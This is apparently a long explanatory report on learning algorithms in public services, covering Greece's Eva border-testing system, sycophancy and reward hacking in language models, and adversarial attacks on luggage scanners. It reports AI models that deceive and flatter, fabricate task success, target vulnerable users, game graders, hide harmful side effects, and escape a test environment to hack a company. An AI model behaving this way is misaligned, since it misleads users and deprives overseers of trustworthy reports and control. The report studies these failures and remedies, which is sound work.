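Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country, with separate types for regions that looked especially risky. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, state the objective as

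maximise the expected total, over all days t, types x and entry points e, of T_x,e(t) × R_x(t)

where T is the number of tests given to travellers of that type at that entry point on that day, and R is the unknown chance that such a traveller is infected. Eva could not exceed the day's test budget at any entry point, which public-health officials set, or test more travellers of a type than arrived.

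Infection rates changed quickly, so Eva used only the latest 14 days of available results. Laboratories took up to 48 hours to return results, and Eva had to fix each day's choices before the day began. Under these conditions, an ordinary bandit algorithm would assign thousands of tests in a row to the type with the highest score, because no results would come back in time to change that score. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues solved this in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* by updating the score after each assigned test as if an average result had already come back. This left the type's estimated infection rate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty. Because the score included a bonus for uncertainty, it fell, and the next test could go to another type.

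Without that bonus, Eva would have tested only the types of traveller that currently looked worst. Within days it would have had no recent data on the others, and an outbreak among them could have gone unnoticed. The designers therefore adjusted Eva so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days. They describe this as roughly enough to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% "with high probability", which overstates how reliably 500 tests can separate the two. At 0.5%, 500 tests find 2.5 cases on average, but there is a 29% chance of finding one or none. At 0.1%, there is a 39% chance of finding at least one. The minimum gave Greece some recent data on each of these types, but a moderate rise in infections could still go unnoticed for two weeks.

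Eva also recorded negative results, which is probably the most important difference from PredPol. Eva could therefore distinguish eight infections in 800 tests from eight in 80, and extra tests made its estimate for a country more precise without making the country look more infected. PredPol receives only incidents, so a patrol that finds nothing does not appear in its data. The correction for PredPol in effect adds back the number of patrols, which the crime counts leave out.

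### How many cases Eva caught

In August and September, Eva processed about 41,830 forms a day, and Greece tested 16.7% of arriving households. Bastani and colleagues estimate that random testing with the same number of tests at each entry point would have caught 54.1% as many infected travellers as Eva did. In October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, the figure was 73.4%.

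Nobody ran the random policy, so the researchers had to estimate its results from Eva's. They used inverse propensity weighting, which multiplies the cases found in each group by

chance of a test under the other policy / chance of a test under Eva

Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from one country and 6,000 from another. Eva tests 80% of the first group and finds 8 cases, and tests 10% of the second and finds 1. Random testing with the same number of tests would cover 20% of all travellers. The expected number of cases found would be 8 × 0.2/0.8 = 2 in the first group and 1 × 0.2/0.1 = 2 in the second. The total of 4 is 44% of the 9 cases Eva finds.

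The method works only if the tested travellers in each group resemble the untested ones. This was more likely because Eva chose travellers at random within each type and border staff picked only 0.6% of arrivals themselves. Eva must also have tested some people in every group that the other policy would reach, because a group with no tests has no results to scale up. Exploration therefore made the evaluation possible as well as keeping the estimates current.

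Two of the researchers' choices may have shifted the result slightly. The first, which favours Eva, was to leave out the 2.5% of cases with the largest weights. These are groups that random testing would have tested far more than Eva did. The second was to group travellers only by country. Eva had concentrated on the riskier regions within some countries, so the people it tested were probably infected more often than other travellers from those countries. The second choice favours random testing and may well matter more.

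Random testing is a weak baseline for measuring what Greece gained by learning from its own tests. A better baseline is a rule that uses published figures to test more people from badly affected countries. During the peak season, rules based on a country's cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have caught 69.0%, 72.7% and 79.7% as many infected travellers per test as Eva, respectively. In October, when tests were less scarce, the three rules would have caught between 87% and 92% as many, so learning is most useful when tests are in short supply.

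### Who pays for exploration

Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, said in WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022) that she wanted to find the most cases today but also to "save some tests to do exploration". For most of the season, about 40% of Eva's tests went to travellers whom a policy aimed only at finding that day's cases would not have chosen. With about 5,300 tests a day, that meant roughly 2,100 people daily had to isolate for a day or two while they waited for a result.

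Exploration also put people in Greece at risk, because it let in some infected travellers who would otherwise have been caught that day. By Eva's estimates, the travellers it tested were about 20% less likely to be infected than those it would have tested without exploring. The benefit was that Greece could notice sooner when a safe country became dangerous.

The burden on travellers was easy to defend because Greece's original plan, testing at random, would have isolated just as many people and caught about half as many cases. But the minimum of 500 tests spread the burden unevenly. People from small countries can face far more testing because there are few of them to learn from. The minimum affects 1% of travellers of one type if 50,000 arrive in a fortnight, but 83% if only 600 arrive.

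The *Nature* editorial *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021) called on scientists to help lay the legal and ethical groundwork for such systems. A sensible place to start would be what happens to the people an agency picks. Stopping and searching people at random would give a police force cleaner data, but unlike Covid testing, it would subject people to a search without any suspicion and leave some with a criminal record for something minor.

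Exploration can also benefit the people it affects. New York could inspect a small random sample of buildings whose tenants have never complained. The city would learn how many hazards its complaint data miss, and some of those tenants would get a dangerous boiler repaired. Landlords would bear most of the inconvenience. Without the inspections, tenants would remain exposed to any undetected hazards.

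An agency can reduce the harm further by not penalizing people while it collects data from their cases. A benefits office might check a random sample of claims to find out where errors occur. It should keep paying those claimants during the check, since it had no reason to suspect them.

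## Learning bad behaviour from people and from faulty rewards

A feedback loop leaves a system with wrong information, such as an inflated crime rate for one district. Systems can also learn bad conduct, including abuse, flattery and cheating. Hostile users may teach it deliberately, and well-meaning users may teach it by accident, by approving answers that please them. Even without users, a system can learn to cheat from training tasks that it can pass by cheating. The remedies differ too, because filtering out insults doesn't stop a system from learning flattery from satisfied users.

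### Tay and its abusive users

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Within hours it repeated users' racist remarks and then produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day and apologised that Friday in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Some of Tay's abusive posts required no learning. Neowin, a technology news site, explained that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, and that this produced some of the hateful posts. Neither outlet gives the share of abusive posts that were repetitions. Stuff's *Microsoft: Sorry about our racist, abusive Twitter bot* quotes Microsoft as blaming a coordinated attack that exploited "a vulnerability in Tay" and admitting "a critical oversight". Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was.

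Tay is weak evidence about RL, though people often cite it as a warning about systems that learn from the public. Microsoft did not describe any reward that Tay was trained to maximise. The abusive posts that Tay composed itself could have come from retraining on users' messages, from imitating the conversation in progress, or from its original data, and outsiders can't tell which. Other posts repeated users' words, and a hand-written copying rule would have done the same damage. A moderator who read the posts before publication would have stopped most of them, so Tay is better evidence about the risks of letting a system act without human review than about learning.

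### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In a better documented case, the users meant no harm. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists worse effects than flattery: the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

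In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that users' ratings had contributed. It had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company still considered this signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but said the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the reward is the main score plus w times the user's approval. A candid answer has a main score of 8 and an approval of 5, and a flattering answer has 6 and 9. With w at 0.4, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 10 to 9.6. With w at 0.6, the flattering answer does, 11.4 to 11. The model's behaviour changes because w has passed 0.5, without anyone having to decide that flattery is good, and even though the candid answer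 still has the higher main score.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's tests before release also failed to catch the problem with the update. Testers were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare their reactions. These tests measured approval, so they were likely to favour a model trained on approval. For a similar reason, the speed-limit system on Interstate 24 looked better than it was when its designers judged it by its own radar.

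OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It had also adjusted the model's default personality in the same update, so the ratings may not be the only cause. Still, this is a rare case in which a company with full access to the model's training has traced a fault in a widely used product to its users' approval.

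### Training a model on simulated approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced much worse behaviour in simulation, as they reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model towards highly rated conversations and away from badly rated ones, let it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They used about 128,000 starting situations of four types.

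| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the wish |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim that it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
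| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model behaved well at the start, except in some of its advice about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), also learned the harmful behaviour.

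In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training finds this policy because it earns more approval than treating everyone alike. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone honest advice earns approval in 79.0% of conversations, and encouraging everyone earns it in 11.6%. Encouraging only the vulnerable 2% and giving everyone else honest advice earns 80.2%, the highest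 score available. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would find two with vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Williams and his co-authors ran their models through public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training. When models wrote out their reasoning first, that reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

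All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that their set-up for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. They chose situations where they expected trouble, so the experiments don't show how often it would arise elsewhere. The finding about the 2% is still a concern, because a public service with a million users probably has many who would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same period with human participants, in which training on people's judgements taught models to mislead them about facts and code.

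The GPT-4o update then showed that rewarding user approval could distort a real product, although the behaviour OpenAI described was less targeted than that in the simulation. Developers can now test for sycophancy, but they have not eliminated it. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, gave Google's new Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy score of 17.0%.

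### Tasks that a model can pass by cheating

Developers also train language models on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The model might write code that works, or code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Both earn full marks, so if the cheat is easier to find, RL strengthens it. This is called reward hacking, and the worry since late 2025 has been that learning it also makes models behave badly in situations unrelated to tests.

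In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, including by attempting sabotage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to such models coming to treat approval from the grader (whatever scores the model's work, often another program) as a goal separate from doing the task. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheat is acceptable there. Cheating is then no longer disobedient, so it is less likely to teach the model to disobey. Højmark and colleagues warn that undesirable behaviour can still carry over.

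In August 2026, Anthropic published another study in which cheating in training led to more serious misbehaviour. The study followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed these incidents on poor operational security, but also on the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions while pursuing a narrow task.

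### Following the grader

Developers' wishes and the grader's rewards usually lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell which one makes a model do good work. Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model guided only by what its developers want should follow the leaders' preference in both cases.

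The table shows how often each version of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise. The versions were saved at different points during one RL run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More RL made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader would reward. When the late version believed that honesty would score well, it kept its promise more often than the earlier version did. Such a model could pass every honesty test that looks like a test and still lie when it thinks that nobody is checking, or that the checker wants something else.

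In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. But a ministry would buy neither the model trained to cheat nor the saved versions of o3. The trend in o3 also varied from task to task and may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of RL, and found no such effect.

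Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) offers one explanation for why training would favour a habit like this. The paper, which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

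Suppose each rewarded use of a habit multiplies its odds by 1.01, and training lasts 1,000 steps. One habit is a trick that works on a single type of task. Another, working out what the grader checks, works on every type but starts out a hundred times rarer. With only one type of task, both habits gain from all 1,000 steps, so the general one stays a hundred times rarer. With ten types, each trick gains from only 100 steps while the general habit still gains from 1,000, so the general habit ends up about 77 times as likely as the trick on each type of task. Real training is far messier, but developers usually add variety to make models more reliable, and it could backfire in this way.

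### How widely current models vary

Gray Swan's tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Three of the figures below come from a Ukrainian report on the results (InternetUA, 2026). One of these, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, also appears in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

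| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer has to check the rate for the exact model, and check again when the vendor replaces it. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use RL heavily. This suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of RL.

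The percentages do not predict how often an agent would cheat in a permit office, because Gray Swan designs its scenarios to reveal cheating. Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly. In one scenario, described by Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Strictly, this is a negative side effect rather than reward hacking, because the harm fell on somebody else.

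Results also depend on the type of task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked. An agency therefore can't rely on an agent's own report of how it completed a job. Cheating can also affect outsiders. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to an evaluation.

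### What carries over to a public service

If a council's chatbot runs on a frozen model, one user's insults cannot change how it answers the next, so most of the fears Tay raised do not apply. But the model keeps the behaviour it learned in training. If it learned that plausibly claiming success earns as much reward as succeeding, it may tell a resident that it has submitted a form when the submission failed, as the model in the booking experiment did.

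Agents can also learn bad behaviour without any change to their parameters, by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated.

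The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Many government offices keep shared case notes. Suppose one agent discovers that it can close a claim by marking a missing document as received. Other agents that read the file may do the same, and the practice could spread through the office overnight without any retraining or hostile user. Vaid's agents worked on test problems, so nobody knows how fast this would happen with benefit claims. Keeping agents from reading one another's completed cases unless they need to would be a simple precaution.

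The remaining route is a later update, in which an agency or its vendor may train the chatbot on citizens' ratings. Ratings are an especially poor reward for public advice. A claimant who is told "you probably qualify" is likely to give a thumbs-up that afternoon, even if the claim is refused six weeks later. A claimant whom the chatbot wrongly discourages from applying may never learn of the mistake. In both cases, the model would be trained on a rating that doesn't reflect whether its advice was right.

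An agency can end up with a flattering model even if it collects no ratings itself. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update on the reactions of ChatGPT users, and governments are among ChatGPT's customers. An official who used it in the last days of April 2025 could have received the flattering version even though the agency had changed nothing. An agency should therefore ask whether the vendor trains on user ratings, and whether it can stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

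### Which remedies work

The obvious first step is to filter the feedback. Williams and colleagues had a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples worked even less well. With up to 75% of the training data made up of these examples, harmful advice in the therapy-style conversations hardly fell, yet the models did better on public safety tests, which would have misled an agency that relied on them.

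Waiting for better feedback should help when harm appears late, though there is little direct evidence for this. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A benefits office could similarly hold back a rating until it has decided the claim, then count the advice as good only if it was correct. Williams and colleagues tried training over longer conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to be informative. They also cite earlier work suggesting that longer horizons could make manipulation worse, because a system rewarded for how people feel months later has more time to influence them. Rewarding correct advice would be safer than rewarding satisfaction, even if the office measured satisfaction much later.

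Delaying an update helps only if developers use the time to measure the right thing. Another month of A/B tests would probably have recorded more approval for the flattering version of GPT-4o.

There is better evidence for changing the grader, though it comes from a different task. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. The auditor hacked both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was more robust. The training also had to include targets with no hidden bad behaviour, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms. A fraud detector needs honest claims in its training data for the same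 reason.

Adding more graders is less certain to help if a model has learned to work out what each grader wants. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can score as well as an honest one throughout training, so training has nothing to correct. An agency can at least keep some checks out of training, such as having a caseworker reopen a random sample of finished cases. It could also use citizens' ratings to choose which conversations to read, but never as a reward.

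Developers can also train a fault out of a model once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design extra training against ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and they worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the results apply only to faults with a good public test, and the model that manipulated 2% of its users passed the public tests.

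Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is the only one of these remedies that has clearly succeeded in a mass-market product. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. The company still had the old version and knew within days that it was needed, because the flattery was obvious to users and they complained. If a chatbot wrongly reassures claimants, they have no reason to complain until their claims are refused. A rollback at that point would protect later claimants, but the office would have to find the earlier ones in its logs and reopen their cases. If agents had copied one another's shortcuts, the office would also have to remove the bad examples from the shared files, or the restored version could learn them again.

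## Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument for resistance to manipulation

People have much stronger reasons to mislead a system that pays benefits or checks luggage than a chatbot like Tay. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) argued that an algorithm must resist manipulation once it takes over work in which people will try to cheat it. Nick Bostrom was then a philosopher at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of their chapter is about systems more capable than people and the moral status of machines. They make the argument about manipulation in one paragraph of a section on algorithms that do a single job.

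### How the chapter reaches manipulation

Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with a bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm is not given applicants' race. However, the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. An auditor of a simpler model might discover that it uses the addresses of people who once lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that such algorithms should be transparent to inspection.

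They then argue more generally that an algorithm that takes on "cognitive work with social dimensions" inherits the social requirements of that work, whereas a robot arm that avoids crushing people needs new programming but raises no new ethical problem. One of these social requirements is predictability. Following precedent may look strange to an engineer, but judges do it so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will treat them.

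Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that AI systems should resist manipulation. Their example is a vision system that scans airline luggage for bombs while people deliberately search for its flaws. Someone might find an object that, placed next to a pistol, stops the system from recognising the pistol. Bostrom and Yudkowsky remark that resistance to manipulation is nearly the main criterion in information security but seldom appears in machine-learning journals. They also ask who takes the blame when a system fails and how to make a system safe in situations that nobody foresaw.

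The complaint about journals is out of date. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) lists five general surveys of attacks on machine learning. Companies' practice had changed less by then. Only 6 of the 28 companies in a sample the paper cites were ready to assign staff to building models that resist attacks.

### The argument step by step

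The chapter does not set out premises, so a complete version of the argument has to add some.

| Step | In the chapter? |
|---|---|
| A system that takes over a social function inherits the requirements of that function | Stated |
| Some functions have adversaries, who gain if the system decides wrongly | Stated for the luggage scanner |
| Adversaries search for the cases that the system handles worst | Stated for the luggage scanner |
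| Good average performance says little about those cases | Supplied |
| So designers must build in resistance to manipulation | Stated |
| They must also test for it separately | Supplied |

The argument depends mostly on the premise about average performance, because without it an airport could reply that finding 95% of weapons in a trial already proves a scanner works. Suppose the scanner misses every weapon packed in one unusual way, and only one bag in 100,000 in the trial is packed like that. Someone who discovered this flaw could get any weapon past the scanner, but fixing it would raise the average by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice in the results.

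The argument applies however the system learned. Luggage scanners normally learn from labelled pictures rather than rewards, and a scanner with hand-written rules would also have exploitable flaws. If an RL system keeps learning in service, people can manipulate its rewards as well as its inputs.

### Human officials can be fooled too

One could object that the standard is unfair to machines, since people bribe, flatter and deceive human officials, who also make many honest mistakes. *Semi-supervised contour-driven broad learning system for autonomous segmentation* cites studies in which human luggage screeners succeeded only 80–90% of the time. A scanner that does better might seem acceptable despite a few exploitable flaws.

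But human errors are harder to exploit repeatedly. Suppose officers miss 15% of weapons and a scanner misses 5%. If ten people each try to carry a weapon through, the officers catch 8.5 on average and the scanner catches 9.5. If all ten know a trick that defeats the scanner, it catches none, and the trick works at every airport that runs the same software. A trick that fools one officer may fail with the next, and an officer who becomes suspicious can warn colleagues.

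Airports already hold human screeners to a standard similar to the chapter's. Real weapons are so rare that it is almost impossible to tell from an officer's ordinary work whether they would spot one, and people detect fewer threats when threats are rare. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports therefore project fictional threats onto X-ray images of real bags and record whether the officer reacts. If a job's requirements also apply to any system that takes it over, an automated scanner should face such a test too, with images chosen to exploit its own weaknesses as well as an officer's.

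### Do adversaries really search for the worst case?

There is little evidence that attackers search systematically. Researchers often attack a model by using its internal calculations to find the small change to the input that would do the most damage. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examines systems that detect network intruders, and cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using this method. Outsiders can't see the model's internals and usually can't test it repeatedly. The most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

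So the premise is too strong, but the argument works with a weaker one. An attacker needs to find only one case that works. Somebody who tries crude tricks until a false claim succeeds still ends up far from the average case on which the agency tested its system.

How many people will try to manipulate a system depends on what they stand to gain. Hardly anyone gains by fooling SAHELI, since any mother can request a call. Some travellers to Greece had a reason to mislead Eva, because those it selected had to isolate while they waited for a test result. People have far more reason to attack a system that awards money or clears luggage. An agency should therefore ask who would gain from a wrong decision before it pays for any defence.

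### What happened to the luggage scanner

*X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested a case very close to the example in the chapter. The researchers attacked detectors that look for knives and scissors in X-ray images, using physical objects packed in the same luggage. These detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with both the share of items found and the share of alarms that are correct.

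The table gives the results for 80 images from a commercial scanner. DOAM is a detector designed for luggage, and Faster R-CNN is a general-purpose one.

| Detector | No attack | Attack partly left to chance | Worst case found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4 | 76.2 | 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 75.6 | 24.7 |

These results strongly support the premise that average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. Faster R-CNN scored higher than DOAM without an attack but lower in the worst case. Searching for the worst case also made the attack much more damaging, lowering the detectors' scores by 58 to 71 points, compared with 15 to 20 when part of the attack was left to chance.

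Simulated attacks on four detectors gave a similar result. Adding ordinary objects of the same kind lowered the detectors' scores by only 6 to 12 points, while the full attack lowered them by 42 to 53. In the physical tests, the researchers had no access to the detectors they were attacking, which suggests that different models share some weaknesses.

The experiments have important limits. The paper's introduction describes a successful attack on a commercial inspection system, but only the scanner was commercial. Liu and colleagues trained their own detectors because the vendor's detection software was a business secret. The physical tests covered four kinds of blade and no guns or bombs. The attack's effect also varied. In the worst case, DOAM's score fell to 3.5 for utility knives but only to 66.3 for scissors, and its overall score recovered to 51.0 when the objects shifted slightly.

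The score also falls when a detector mistakes one kind of knife for another or raises a false alarm. An officer would probably open the bag in both cases, so a low score doesn't always mean that a knife would get through. A version of the attack that aimed to make items disappear lowered DOAM's score less in simulation (to 38.8 rather than 23.1) but caused more misses (1,632 rather than 1,274 in a set of 1,776 images). An airport that ranked attacks by the standard score would therefore underrate the more dangerous one.

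Newer scanning models may be better, but a claim of robustness needs careful reading. In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a model that combines vision and language and covers 28 classes of contraband. They report "robust cross-domain generalization", meaning the model works well on images from sources other than its training data. This is useful when an airport buys a different scanner, but it doesn't show whether the model can withstand a passenger who is trying to defeat it.

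### What resistance costs

Raff and colleagues accept that attacks are possible but doubt that most organisations should use resistant models. Training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and resistant models usually make more mistakes on ordinary cases.

They calculate when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of cases that are attacks, and assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If all errors cost the same, and ignoring the cost of training, a resistant model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is lower by less than

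A × p

If the non-resistant model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of cases, the resistant model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, so its accuracy must be at least 94.05%. This margin shrinks as attacks become rarer.

The assumption of equal costs is badly wrong for a luggage scanner, and Raff and colleagues name unequal costs as a reason to reconsider. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives a limit of

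A × p × k / (1 − p + p × k)

Suppose that only one bag in a million is an attack, but that missing it is a million times as bad as searching a bag needlessly. The airport could then justify losing as much as 47.5 points of accuracy. A library that uses a model to recommend books could justify almost no loss of accuracy at the same attack rate.

The calculation also uses a fixed attack rate, but people attack more often once they hear that a trick works. An agency that sees few attacks today may see more after someone publishes a method.

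In the X-ray experiments, making a detector resistant to attack barely affected its accuracy on ordinary images. Liu and colleagues trained one detector on examples of their own attack. It scored 73.5 on ordinary images, compared with 72.2 for a similar undefended detector, and 53.5 under attack, compared with 19.2. Its score under attack was still 20 points lower than on ordinary images, and training on a different type of attack gave little protection. *PBCAT* (2025) reports progress against several kinds of physical attack at once, but its main test was detecting people, not weapons.

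### Checks outside the algorithm

Raff and colleagues also argue that changes to the surrounding system can often reduce the risk better than a resistant model can. In luggage screening, human officers already provide such a safeguard. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes automated explosive detection as an aid that alerts officers while they search the image themselves. Liu and colleagues concede that someone carrying a prohibited item would still struggle to get past the officers, and they advised an airport to keep the officers.

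How much an officer helps depends on which bags the officer sees. Suppose that 100 people carry weapons and use a trick that gets 70 of the weapons past the algorithm. If officers examine every image and miss 15% of those 70, about 10 get through. If officers examine only the bags that the algorithm flags, at least 70 get through. Agencies usually buy automation to save staff time, so they will be tempted to have officers examine only the flagged bags.

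A second algorithm can also check images for attacks. Liu and colleagues trained one to do this, but it labelled only 57–77% of images correctly, and they concluded that it failed to generalise. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because in the same results the algorithm rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one at least 96% of the time. Its alarm threshold was probably set wrongly, and an airport could adjust it.

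This objection changes the conclusion of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't refute the argument. The whole service has to resist manipulation, and the algorithm is only one part of it. An algorithm that is easy to manipulate can be acceptable if people check its output carefully. The less they check, the more the algorithm itself has to resist manipulation.

### Does transparency help the manipulator?

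Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for transparency and resistance to manipulation on the same page, but do not discuss whether the two conflict. CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a project page from a research centre at Columbia University, describes how they can. People have an incentive to game any rule that decides something important, and publishing the rule makes this worse, which discourages agencies from being open.

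The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the chapter calls for transparency to inspection, and an auditor can inspect the mortgage algorithm without the bank publishing it. Predictability is harder to reconcile with resistance to manipulation, because the people subject to a decision must be able to foresee it. Even so, an agency can publish its requirements while keeping some of its checks unpredictable. For example, a tax office can explain every deduction and still choose some of its audits at random.

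An agency can also design a rule assuming that people will learn it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) accounts for how hard it is for people to change each behaviour the rule uses. In a large field experiment in Kenya, rules built this way outperformed those from standard methods. Keeping the rule secret is a poor substitute because it fails once the rule leaks, and it hurts honest applicants who want to know what to send.

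### Learning the rules and avoiding the jam

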